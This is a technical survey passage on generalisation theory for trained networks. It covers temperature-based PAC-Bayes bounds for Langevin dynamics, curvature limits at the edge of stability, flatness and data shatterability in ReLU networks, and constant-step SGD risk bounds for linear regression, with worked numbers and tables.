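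The $\log(1/\delta)$ term comes from optimising a free parameter that strictly has to be fixed before seeing the data. The safer version of the PAC-Bayes bound has $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ instead. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this raises the term from 3.0 to 8.3, which makes little difference when the other term is in the hundreds.

Training time, the number of weights, $L$ and $G$ drop out in step 1 of the proof, because the second law compares only the start of training with a later moment. The bound still depends on the data until the last inequality, which discards the final training loss. Keeping that loss gives a tighter bound that can be computed after training. If the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.4 at $\beta=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, keeping it lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.12.

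Harel and colleagues also construct a training process that overfits partway through, even though its starting and final distributions are both independent of the data. The theorem excludes this process because its stationary distribution gives zero probability to models that the starting distribution can produce.

### The temperature bound in numbers

With standard initialisation, the outputs of a wide network have mean zero and a variance of order 1, so the initial loss is modest and nearly the same for every dataset. A two-class network that outputs zero has a logistic loss of $\log2=0.693$. With this initial loss, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.06 at $\beta=100$, 0.19 at $\beta=1{,}000$ and 0.59 at $\beta=10{,}000$. Random guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.5, so even if the training error is zero, the bound is informative only for $\beta$ below about 7,200.

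The step-summed bound of Negrea and colleagues is smaller at first. With $\eta=0.001$, $\beta=1{,}000$ and $L=1$, it takes about 14 million steps to reach 0.19, but $L=1$ is a favourable choice for this bound. With the $L$ of 79 that Kuzborskij and Lampert observed on MNIST, the two bounds cross after about 2,200 steps.

At $\beta=n$, the divergence is at most $n\log2$, or one bit per training example, which is just enough to store $n$ coin flips. A sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, which applies when the training error is zero, bounds the population error by $1-e^{-A}$, where $A=(\beta\,\mathbb E\hat F(w_0)+\log(n/\delta))/n$. This bound is 0.50, the error of random guessing, at $\beta=10{,}000$ and 0.07 at $\beta=1{,}000$.

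In the random-label test, the formula gives almost the same value for true and random labels. This was a defect in the earlier bounds because the networks fitted both, but strong enough noise prevents a network from fitting random labels. Coin-flip labels give a population error of 0.5, so at $\beta=1{,}000$ the average training error must stay above 0.31 however long training lasts. Harel and colleagues regard this as an advantage of noise, since an engineer can tell from the high training error that the model has learned nothing.

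For the example problem, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=1{,}000$, each starting weight must have a variance of 0.01. The initial loss is then at most about 0.505, and the temperature bound is 0.16 for a gap measured with a loss capped at 1. The stability bound with projection was 0.040, which is tighter because it uses strong convexity. The temperature bound depends on the loss only through its initial value, so it would be the same for a deep network with the same initial loss.

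### Earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics

Time-independent bounds already existed, but each had a limitation. In 2017 Maxim Raginsky, Alexander Rakhlin and Matus Telgarsky bounded how quickly the process approaches its stationary distribution, which can take time exponential in the number of weights. Later bounds by Wenlong Mou and colleagues and by Futoshi Futami and Masahiro Fujisawa contain gradient norms measured along the path. Jian Li, Xuanyuan Luo and Mingda Qiao proved a bound with known constants, but it includes a factor of $e^{4\beta C}$, where $C$ bounds the loss. For $\beta=1{,}000$ and $C=0.693$, this factor has more than 1,200 digits.

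Harel and colleagues' bound depends on $\beta$ and the initial loss only through $\sqrt{\beta C}$. Their proof avoids the exponential factor because it needs to know only that the divergence does not rise, not how fast it falls. The path-wide bounds that Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues proved in 2024 grow with time, but they give a stronger guarantee because they cover every moment of a run at once.

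### Tests on small datasets

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, made by splitting the ten classes into two groups of five. They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers for the first two datasets and a convolutional network for SVHN. They trained for 60 to 80 epochs with $\eta=0.01$. The bounds hold with probability 0.99.

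| Dataset | $\beta$ | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $0.03n$ | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| MNIST | $0.4n$ | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1% |
| MNIST | $n$ | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3% |
| MNIST | no noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | none |
| SVHN | $0.01n$ | 7.5% | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| SVHN | $0.4n$ | 1.8% | 3.7% | 37.2% |
| SVHN | $n$ | 1.2% | 3.4% | 58.9% |

The test error is at most the training error plus the bound. On all three datasets this sum is below 50 per cent for $\beta$ up to $0.4n$, so the bound is not vacuous in that range, and one can compute the bound before training. But the lowest guaranteed errors are for the least accurate models. On SVHN the lowest guaranteed error is 13.4 per cent, at $\beta=0.01n$, where the actual test error is 10.3 per cent. At $\beta=n$ the test error is a third as large, but the guarantee is useless.

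The bound always rises with $\beta$, but the measured gap sometimes falls. On MNIST the gap grew overall as the noise fell, from under 1 percentage point to 2.3 points without noise. On SVHN the gap was 2.9 points at the strongest noise, 1.9 at $\beta=0.4n$ and 2.9 again at $\beta=2n$, while the bound increased fourteenfold. At $\beta=n$ the bound was about 50 times the gap on MNIST and 27 times on SVHN.

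In another test, each input was a string of 70 bits, and the label was the parity of three of those bits. Networks overfitted when $\beta$ was $n^2$ or more and generalised better when $\beta$ was between $1.5n$ and $12n$. The bound was below the trivial value in several of these runs.

None of the values in the table is strictly a guarantee, because the theorem assumes infinitely small steps and a twice-differentiable loss, while the experiments used finite steps and ReLU networks. The experiments mainly show that networks can still learn at noise levels where the formula gives an informative number.

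Whether that holds more widely depends on how much the noise raises the training loss. Harel and colleagues calculated this increase for linear regression with $p$ weights and Gaussian inputs. At the stationary distribution, each weight adds about $1/(2\beta)$ to the training loss, so the total is about $p/(2\beta)$, or 0.01 for 20 weights and $\beta=1{,}000$. Keeping the extra loss small requires $\beta$ to be much larger than $p$, and a small bound requires $\beta$ to be much smaller than $n$. Both conditions can hold only if there are far more examples than weights. A neural network with many flat directions may avoid this restriction, because noise along a flat direction barely raises the loss, but the linear analysis does not establish this.

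### Three assumptions behind the formula

For starting weights of variance $v$, the weight decay must have strength $\lambda=1/(\beta v)$ to match the starting distribution. A mismatch adds the divergence between two Gaussians to the numerator, and this grows with the number of weights. Halving $\lambda$ without changing the initialisation adds about 0.097 per weight. With a million weights, $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1{,}000$, this raises the bound from 0.19 to 2.2. If the mismatch affects only one layer, the added term grows only with that layer's weights. An unbounded space requires some weight decay, because without it the process generally has no stationary probability distribution, and a large network could eventually memorise its labels.

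The noise must also be equally strong in all directions. The proof allows its strength to grow with the training loss, but the noise from SGD's random choice of batches is much stronger in some directions than in others and may be absent in many. The distribution of the weights can then collapse onto a lower-dimensional surface, where its divergence from the prior is infinite. The guarantee for a single run, rather than for an average over the noise, depends on the largest possible initial loss instead of the average initial loss, and that maximum can be infinite or grow with the size of the model.

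The bound assumes infinitely small steps. Neither $\eta$ nor $b$ appears in it, so it cannot be used to compare two learning rates. The second-law argument also works for discrete steps, including those of SGD with randomly drawn batches, if one can find the stationary distribution. For most losses nobody can, and the known approximations make the bound depend on the number of weights or the curvature again. One workaround is to reject some steps at random by a rule that restores the Gibbs distribution, but this changes the algorithm.

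A quadratic loss shows how the step size would return. Along a direction of curvature $\alpha$, Langevin dynamics with step size $\eta$ settles into a Gaussian with variance

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha\,(1-\eta\alpha/2)}.$$

For small $\eta$ this is the Gibbs value, $1/(\beta\alpha)$. At $\eta=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.1$, the largest curvature in the example problem, it is 38 per cent larger, and it grows without bound as $\eta$ approaches $2/\alpha$.

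## The curvature limit on large steps and the shape of the data

Gradient descent without noise has the same limit of $2/\alpha$ on its step size. For a given step size $\eta$, the limit rules out sharply curved solutions. In small networks, this leads to a generalisation bound that contains the step size and the positions of the training inputs, but no mutual information.

### The largest curvature a step size allows

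Take a single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac12\alpha w^2$. The gradient is $\alpha w$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{k+1}=(1-\eta\alpha)\,w_k.$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $|1-\eta\alpha|<1$, which means $\alpha<2/\eta$. For a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the curvature limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands a little closer. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and a weight that starts 0.01 from the minimum is 0.58 away after 10 steps and 33 away after 20.

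A model with many weights behaves in the same way near a minimum, where the loss is approximately quadratic. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the $i$-th eigenvector of the Hessian by $1-\eta\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the curvature in that direction. One direction with a curvature above $2/\eta$ is enough to drive the weights away. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the precise result that gradient descent on the quadratic approximation stays near a minimum, from every nearby starting point, if and only if the sharpness (the largest $\alpha_i$) is at most $2/\eta$.

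The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and training typically reaches the edge of stability and stays there without diverging. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises an explanation by Alex Damian and colleagues. Once the sharpness passes the limit, the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction. Higher-order terms of the loss turn this oscillation into a slow drift towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

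A network is called flat at step size $\eta$ if the sharpness of its training loss is at most $2/\eta$. A bound that holds for all flat networks covers every run that ends in one, whatever path it took. These networks need not be minima or reachable by gradient descent. Such a bound still relies on uniform convergence, but over a class that shrinks as the step size grows.

### From curvature to a norm

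For two-layer ReLU networks, flatness limits the size of the weights. Let the network be

$$f(x)=\sum_k v_k\max(0,\;w_k^\top x-b_k)+c,$$

with inputs of length at most $R$, and let the training loss $\hat F$ be half the mean squared error. Its Hessian has two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top+\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla^2f(x_i).$$

The second part can lower the sharpness by at most $2(R+1)\sqrt{2\hat F}$, and it vanishes if the network fits every label exactly.

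The largest eigenvalue of the first part is at least the squared length of the average gradient, $\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)$. The output bias $c$ always contributes 1 to this squared length. For neuron $k$, let $P_k$ be the share of training examples on which it fires (gives a non-zero output). Let $h_k$ be the average distance of those examples from the neuron's boundary, and $\bar x_k$ their average position. The average gradient with respect to $v_k$ is $\|w_k\|P_kh_k$, and the one with respect to $w_k$ and $b_k$ together has length $|v_k|P_k\sqrt{1+\|\bar x_k\|^2}$. Since $a^2+b^2\ge2ab$, neuron $k$ adds at least $2|v_k|\|w_k\|\,g_k$, where

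$$g_k=P_k^2\,h_k\sqrt{1+\|\bar x_k\|^2}.$$

The sharpness is therefore at least $1+2\sum_k|v_k|\|w_k\|g_k-2(R+1)\sqrt{2\hat F}$, and in a flat network it is at most $2/\eta$. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2\hat F}.$$

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves this inequality for inputs of any dimension. Earlier work by Mor Shpigel Nacson and colleagues assumed that the network fits the data exactly.

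With $R=1$ and an exact fit, the right-hand side is 9.5 at $\eta=0.1$, 2 at $\eta=0.4$ and 0 at $\eta=2$. For larger steps, no exact fit is flat, because the output bias alone gives a curvature of 1. A training loss of 0.5 adds 2 to each value.

Without the factor $g_k$, the left-hand side would be the network's path norm. The factor makes the limit much stricter for some neurons than for others. A neuron that fires on half of the examples, at an average distance of 0.4 from its boundary, has a $g_k$ of at least 0.1. For a neuron that fires on one example in a thousand, at an average distance of 0.01, $g_k$ is about $10^{-8}$. The second neuron can therefore have weights about ten million times larger without adding more to the left-hand side. The limit barely restrains neurons that fire on very few examples. It also barely restrains neurons that fire on all but a few, because each is the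 sum of a linear function and a mirrored neuron that fires only on those few. For this reason, Liang and colleagues use the smaller of the two neurons' values of $g_k$.

### One input variable

The inequality is easiest to interpret for a single input variable. The network's graph is then made of straight segments, and each neuron adds a kink where the slope changes by $|v_kw_k|$. The left-hand side adds up these changes, giving the most weight to kinks in the middle of the data.

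This makes it hard for a flat network to fit noisy labels. If $n$ inputs are spaced about $1/n$ apart and the labels contain noise of a fixed size, the slope has to change by the order of $n$ at each point, or $n^2$ in total. The limit caps this total at order $1/\eta$. Qiao and colleagues proved that gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit of noisy labels unless $\eta$ is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, however many neurons the network has. With 1,000 examples, the step size would have to be of order one in a million or smaller.

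They also proved that if a flat network's training loss has fallen below the noise level and the total change in slope of the true function is bounded, the network's squared error against the true function falls as $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible rate, and provably neither kernel methods nor the very wide networks that Arora and colleagues studied can match it. The result requires no weight decay or early stopping. In simulations, larger steps gave functions with fewer straight pieces, and the error first fell and then rose as the step size $\eta$ increased.

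The rate applies only to an interval strictly inside the range of the data, because the factor $g_k$ vanishes at the ends. Liang and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole range and got a weaker rate of $n^{-4/11}$. They also showed that no method can do better than $n^{-1/2}$ for all functions that satisfy the weighted limit. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the rate inside the range is 0.0006. Over the whole range, the guarantee is 0.035 and the best possible result is 0.01.

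### Many input variables

Most points of a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface, so the edge of the data matters much more than in low dimensions. Suppose the inputs are uniform in the $d$-dimensional unit ball. For a neuron whose boundary lies at distance $t$ from the centre, the weighting factor falls roughly as $(1-t)^{d+2}$ near the surface. With $d=10$ and $t=0.9$, $(1-t)^{d+2}$ is $10^{-12}$.

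Such a neuron is active only on a small cap of the ball, and the number of non-overlapping caps that fit on the surface grows exponentially with $d$. Liang and colleagues built functions that are hard to learn by placing one neuron on each cap, with a peak output of either 1 or −1. Caps of depth $\varepsilon^2$ allow about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ neurons, with a total weighted norm of about $\varepsilon^{d+3}$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, ignoring constants, this gives 512 neurons with a total weighted norm of about 0.0001, far below any limit set by a realistic step size. Learning the function requires examples in most of the caps.

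The generalisation gap of flat networks is therefore at most of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and in the worst case at least of order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the gap is known to be at most about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. In 50 dimensions, halving $n^{-1/4}$ takes 16 times as much data, while halving the lower bound for flat networks takes about 47 million times as much. Above seven dimensions, $2/(d+1)$ is less than $1/4$, so these bounds prove that flat networks do worse in the worst case. In seven or fewer dimensions, they don't settle the comparison.

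Liang and colleagues saw such neurons in experiments and named the effect neural shattering. They trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with 10 input variables, using a linear target function and labels with noise of variance 1. With $\eta=0.9$ and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around $2/\eta\approx2.2$, as the theory assumes, but each neuron fired on at most about 10 per cent of the examples. The error against the noiseless target, measured at the training inputs, was 1.105, about the variance of the noise, so the network had reproduced the noise. With $\eta=0.01$ and weight decay of 0.1, the error was 0.055. Because the runs differed in both step size and weight decay, the comparison does not isolate the effect of step size. In a separate five-dimensional test, larger steps left more of the neurons firing on only a few examples.

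In another set of experiments with 32 to 512 examples, they plotted the error against $n$ on log-log axes. At $\eta=0.2$ without weight decay, the error fell only as about $n^{-0.1}$ in five dimensions, so ten times as much data would reduce it by about a fifth. With weight decay and a smaller step, it fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$ in every dimension tested.

### Deep and shallow data

Real images have thousands of input variables, and networks trained on them often generalise, so the uniform ball cannot be a good model of real data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distance from the centre with half-space depth, which applies to any distribution. The half-space depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. For data spread along a line, a point with a fifth of the data to its left has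 depth 0.2, and the end points have depth close to 0. If the data lie on the surface of a sphere, every point has depth 0, because the plane that touches the sphere there has all the other points on one side.

Choose a threshold $T$ and call the points of depth at least $T$ the deep region. If a neuron's boundary crosses this region, at least a share $T$ of the data lies on each side of it, so its weighting factor cannot be tiny. If the boundary misses the region, the neuron is either always on or always off there and contributes only a linear function. Inside the deep region, the path norm of the non-linear part is therefore limited, and standard results bound the gap. For the remaining points, the proof assumes the worst possible error. Leaving out factors that depend on $\eta$ and on the size of the outputs, the bound is

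$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\mathbb P(\text{depth}<T)\;+\;g_T^{-\frac{d}{2d+3}}\;n^{-\frac{d+3}{4d+6}},$$

where $g_T$ is the smallest factor of any neuron whose boundary crosses the deep region. Raising $T$ increases $g_T$ but leaves more of the data outside, and the best $T$ balances the two terms.

Liang and colleagues call data highly shatterable if neurons can easily cut it into many small separate pieces. They propose measuring shatterability by the reciprocal of the average depth. This measure is 4 for data spread continuously along a line, where the average depth is always 1/4, and infinite for data on a sphere. It works best for distributions that look the same in every direction, and they treat it as a rough guide for others.

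To test the idea, they defined a family of distributions in the unit ball in which a share $\varepsilon^\theta$ of the data lies within $\varepsilon$ of the surface. The smaller $\theta$ is, the more of the data lies near the surface. When $\theta$ is below about 1.5 (slightly more in low dimensions), the upper bound falls as $n^{-\theta/(2d+4\theta)}$, and a similar formula applies above that. The lower bound is of order $n^{-2\theta/(d-1+2\theta)}$. For $d=5$, the formulas imply that ten times as much data reduces the bounds as follows.

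| $\theta$ | Fall in the upper bound | Fall in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 63% |
| 5 | 28% | 81% |

Both bounds worsen as the data move towards the surface, so the trend is real, although the two bounds are far apart. Liang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to using a single threshold $T$, which ignores any restraint on neurons in the shallow region. When they trained networks on data with these four values of $\theta$, the error also fell faster with $n$ for larger $\theta$.

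On the sphere itself, flatness gives no protection. For any $n$ distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any labels between $-D$ and $D$, there is a network with at most $n$ neurons that fits every label exactly and has a sharpness of at most

$$1+\frac{D^2+2}{n}.$$

When the examples lie on a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the rest, so each neuron can fire on exactly one example. The neuron can fit that example with an activation equal to the label's absolute value and an output weight of 1 or −1 to match its sign. The gradient with respect to the neuron's parameters then has a squared length of at most $D^2+2$. Averaging over the examples divides this by $n$, and the output bias adds 1. With 2,000 examples and $D=1$, the sharpness is at most 1.0015, so the network counts as flat at every step size up to about 1.997.

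The construction works for random labels as well as true ones, so any bound that covers all flat networks but ignores how the inputs are distributed must be useless. The construction needs the thresholds $b_k$. Without them, and for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, Liang and colleagues obtain a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$.

### Data on a few lines

Structured data can be much harder to shatter. Suppose the inputs come from $J$ unit balls, each in its own $m$-dimensional subspace of the full $d$-dimensional space. For $m=1$ these are line segments. A plane crosses a line at one point, so each neuron adds just one kink to the function along that line, whatever the value of $d$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every flat network then satisfies

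$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac1\eta-\frac12+4M\Big)^{\frac{m}{m^2+4m+3}}M^2J^{4/m}\,n^{-\frac1{2m+4}}+M^2J\sqrt{\frac1{2n}}.$$

$M$ is the largest of 1, the size of the labels and the size of the network's outputs. The rate in $n$ depends on $m$ but not on $d$, although the bound hides logarithms, as well as constants that may depend on $d$.

For $m=1$ and $M=1$, the first factor has exponent 1/8 and the rate is $n^{-1/6}$. The first factor is $13.5^{1/8}=1.38$ at $\eta=0.1$ and $6^{1/8}=1.25$ at $\eta=0.4$. Quadrupling the step size lowers the main term by about 10 per cent, as would using 1.8 times as much data. The exponent of this factor is at most 2/15 for every $m$, so the step size always has a weak effect.

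The number of lines, $J$, matters far more. With $J=20$, the factor $J^4$ is 160,000. For 2,000 examples at $\eta=0.4$, the main term is about 56,000 even if the hidden constant is 1. The squared error cannot exceed 4 when outputs and labels are at most 1 in absolute value, and it would take about $10^{28}$ examples to bring the main term down to that level. The bound is explicit in the step size, the number of examples and the shape of the data, but it is vacuous here.

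Much of this factor is unnecessary. Liang and colleagues say in their proof that they use the power $4/m$ for a "clean format". For $m=1$ the proof actually gives $J^{5/12}$, which is 3.5 for 20 lines. Of the exponent $5/12$, $1/4$ comes from the lower weighting of neurons when each line holds only part of the data, and $1/6$ comes from the smaller number of examples on each line. The main term is then about 1.2, again taking the hidden constant as 1. But the proof also gives the second term in full, $4M^2J\sqrt{\log(4J/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 3.4 for $\delta=0.05$, so the total still exceeds 4.

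$M$ may also depend on $\eta$, because it includes the largest output of the trained network, which is unknown before training. Setting $M=1$ is the most favourable choice, but it does not fit experiments whose labels contain noise of variance 1.

### What happened in the experiments

Liang and colleagues compared the two extremes, inputs on a sphere and inputs on 20 lines, in 50 dimensions. They trained 1,024 neurons on 2,000 examples of a quadratic target function with label noise of variance 1, using $\eta=0.4$ for 10,000 steps. The sharpness hovered around $2/\eta=5$ in both cases. On the sphere, the error against the noiseless target was 1.02, so the network had reproduced the noise, which it did within 2,000 steps. On the lines, the error was 0.07. Most neurons fired on less than 10 per cent of the sphere data, whereas many fired on 10 to 40 per cent of the line data. The errors differed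 greatly even though the step size was the same and the sharpness was about the same, and no bound based on $\eta$ and $n$ alone could predict that difference.

As in the shattering experiments, the error is measured at the training inputs. It shows whether a network resists noise but does not directly measure how well the network predicts on new inputs.

The experiments also varied the ambient dimension while keeping the 20 lines. On a logarithmic plot of error against $n$, the slopes were nearly the same for 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions. For inputs uniform in a ball, the slopes became flatter as the dimension grew. This supports the claim that the rate depends on the dimension of the lines, even though the bound's value is far from the measured errors.

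Real images do not lie exactly on lines or planes. To test them, Liang and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST digits, replaced the digit labels with the outputs of a fixed network plus noise of variance 1, and trained a network of 512 neurons with $\eta=0.2$. They repeated the test with Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions, which lie close to a sphere. The network fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs within a few hundred steps. On the digits, the error against the noiseless labels stayed well below the noise level and began to rise only after thousands of steps. The bound cannot describe this eventual overfitting because it does not contain the number of steps. Examples of low depth had larger errors, as the proof assumes.

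### Are flat solutions better?

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better, and experiments by Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017. In the same year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the sharpness but not the network's predictions. For a single neuron with both weights equal to 1 that exactly fits one example with input 1, this rescaling raises the sharpness from $1^2+1^2=2$ to $10^2+0.1^2=100.01$.

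This shows that a sharp solution can generalise as well as a flat one, but it does not contradict the bounds above, because rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat. In the example, the sharpness is $v^2+w^2$, which is at least $2|vw|$. Rescaling keeps $vw$ fixed at 1, so the sharpness never falls below 2. The derivation of the weighted norm uses the same inequality, and rescaling does not change the product $|v_k|\|w_k\|$.

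Whether flat solutions can fail to generalise is a separate question, and the answer depends on the loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, studied logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss that most classifiers use. For $n$ equally spaced inputs and any labels of $\pm1$, they constructed a network whose output is $\gamma$ times the label at every input, with a sharpness of at most the order of

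$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For $n=100$ and $\gamma=20$ this is 0.0004, ignoring the constant. The sharpness tends to zero as the outputs grow, because logistic loss is almost flat for confident predictions. A network that has memorised random labels can therefore be arbitrarily flat, whereas with squared loss and a single input variable, every exact fit of noisy labels is sharp. Qiao and Wang recover a guarantee by adding conditions. They show that networks with weights of limited size cannot overfit, and that if the trained network also does reasonably well overall, flatness gives a near-optimal rate in the region where the true labels are uncertain.

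The failure also occurs outside neural networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minimisers can generalise poorly even when the loss is convex and smooth and some model has no error. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an algorithm that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, can also generalise poorly under these conditions.

Experiments on larger networks support the same conclusion. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that training with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation. In a synthetic classification task, a tighter boundary between the classes raised the sharpness even when the models generalised perfectly. If the target function has sharp bends, the solution will be sharp too, and flatness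 then depends on the task as much as on the quality of the fit.

Kwag and colleagues tested how the curvature limit affects different parts of a training set. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent, squared loss and $\eta=0.01$. When the sharpness first reached $2/\eta=200$, they split the run in two. One copy kept the same step size. The other halved it, which raised the limit to 400 and temporarily moved training away from the edge of stability. They compared the copies at equal values of step size times number of steps.

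The copy that stayed at the edge was faster to learn both pictures that the experimenters had pushed far from their class average and typical pictures with deliberately wrong labels. It was slower to learn correctly labelled typical pictures and pictures near the boundary between the classes. Training at the edge therefore sped up the memorisation of wrong labels here, although the one-dimensional theory suggests that large steps prevent it. Most of the effect disappeared when the experimenters pushed each distant picture in a different random direction. With cross-entropy loss, the copy at the edge learned only the wrongly labelled pictures faster. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew.

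The positive results for the curvature limit concern two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, and each of these restrictions is difficult to remove. In deeper networks, the first layers change the shape of the data that later layers receive, so the depth of the original inputs may not be the relevant one. Liang and colleagues leave open how the limit acts through several layers. Qiao and colleagues expect their argument to carry over to SGD with a stochastic definition of stability, but their rates are for full batches only. Even for two layers, none of the theorems guarantees that gradient descent ends in a flat network with a low training loss, although it usually did in the experiments.

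## Linear regression: risk in terms of step size and data spectrum

In linear regression with squared loss, the curvature is the same at all weights, so we can follow the SGD recursion from the first step to the last without assuming where training ends. This gives a formula for the population risk itself, in terms of the step size, the number of examples and the geometry of the data.

### The upper and lower bounds

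*Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyses SGD without weight decay. Each step uses one new example, so $b=1$ and $T=n$, and the output is the average of the weights along the path. The loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ is $\tfrac12(x^\top w-y)^2$. The excess risk of $w$ is $F(w)-F(w^*)$, where $F$ is the population risk and $w^*$ minimises it.

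The Hessian of the population risk is the matrix $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, which the literature calls the data covariance. Its eigenvalues $\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots$ form the data spectrum and measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let $A$ be their sum, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, and $u_i$ the distance from the starting weights to $w^*$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. Let $k$ be the number of eigenvalues that are at least $1/(\eta n)$, and define

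$$D=k+(\eta n)^2\sum_{i>k}\alpha_i^2,\qquad B=\frac{1}{(\eta n)^2}\sum_{i\le k}\frac{u_i^2}{\alpha_i}+\sum_{i>k}\alpha_iu_i^2,$$

$$U=\sum_{i\le k}u_i^2+\eta n\sum_{i>k}\alpha_iu_i^2.$$

For every step size $\eta<1/(\varphi A)$, the upper bound is

$$\text{expected excess risk}\le2B+\frac{2}{1-\eta\varphi A}\Big(\sigma^2+\frac{2\varphi U}{\eta n}\Big)\frac Dn.$$

The constant $\varphi$ limits how heavy the tails of the inputs may be, and is 3 for Gaussian inputs. If the label noise is Gaussian and independent of the input, $n\ge500$ and $\eta<1/\alpha_1$, there is also a lower bound:

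$$\text{expected excess risk}\ge\frac{B}{100}+\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{50}+\frac{\psi\,U}{1000\,\eta n}\Big)\frac Dn.$$

$\psi$ is a second constant that depends on the tails. The paper gives it as 2 for Gaussian inputs, but by direct calculation it can be at most 1. The difference hardly matters because the term containing $\psi$ is tiny.

Zou and colleagues call $k$ the effective dimension, but the rest of this section follows later papers in using that name for $D$. Neither bound contains the number of weights, which may be infinite.

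### Why the cut at $1/(\eta n)$ matters

The proof splits the run into two hypothetical ones. The first starts where the real run starts but uses noiseless labels, and its remaining error is the bias. The second starts at $w^*$ and uses the noisy labels, and its error is the variance. Each SGD update is linear in the weights, so the two errors add up to the error of the real run. The factors of 2 in the upper bound come from the inequality $(\sqrt{\text{bias}}+\sqrt{\text{variance}})^2\le2\,\text{bias}+2\,\text{variance}$.

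Consider the bias along one eigenvector, ignoring the randomness of the inputs. Each step multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $1-\eta\alpha_i$, so the average distance over the run is

$$u_i\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\alpha_i)^n}{\eta\alpha_in}.$$

If $\eta\alpha_in$ is large, the power is close to zero and the average is about $u_i/(\eta\alpha_in)$. The excess risk in this direction is $\alpha_i/2$ times the squared distance, which gives the terms $u_i^2/\alpha_i$ in $B$. If $\eta\alpha_in$ is far below 1, the weights have hardly moved in this direction, so its contribution to the excess risk remains of order $\alpha_iu_i^2$, as it was at the start.

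For the variance, the proof shows that each direction adds at most about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1-(1-\eta\alpha_i)^n\big)^2.$$

Above the cut, the bracket is close to 1 and each direction adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the risk, as much as one weight adds in classical regression with few weights. Below the cut, the bracket is about $\eta\alpha_in$, so each direction adds much less. SGD has not run long enough to learn these directions or to fit their noise.

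The variance also comes from differences between examples. Even with perfect labels, the gradient on a single example points in a somewhat different direction from the average gradient, and the terms with $U$ account for this.

### An example with eigenvalues $1/i^2$

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance eigenvalues $\alpha_i=1/i^2$, the label noise has variance 1, and training starts from zero. The eigenvalues sum to 1.645, so the upper bound allows step sizes below 0.20. With $\eta=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the cutoff $1/(\eta n)$ is 0.001. The 31st eigenvalue is just above it and the 32nd just below, so $k=31$.

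In the fifth direction, $\eta\alpha_in$ is 40, and only a fortieth of the original distance remains in the averaged weights. In the hundredth direction it is 0.1, so 90 per cent of the original distance remains after 10,000 steps, and the direction adds less than 1 per cent of $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance. The 31 directions above the cut contribute 31 to the effective dimension $D$ and those below it contribute 10.7, so $D$ is 41.7.

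The bias also depends on $w^*$, for which the table uses two choices. In the fading target, which Zou and colleagues used in their experiments, the $i$-th coordinate of $w^*$ is $1/i$. In the flat target, every coordinate is 1. The variance column shows $\sigma^2D/n$ and the bias columns show $B$, all without the theorem's constants.

| $\eta$ | $k$ | $D$ | Variance | Bias, fading target | Bias, flat target |
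|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 41.7 | 0.0042 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 12.9 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
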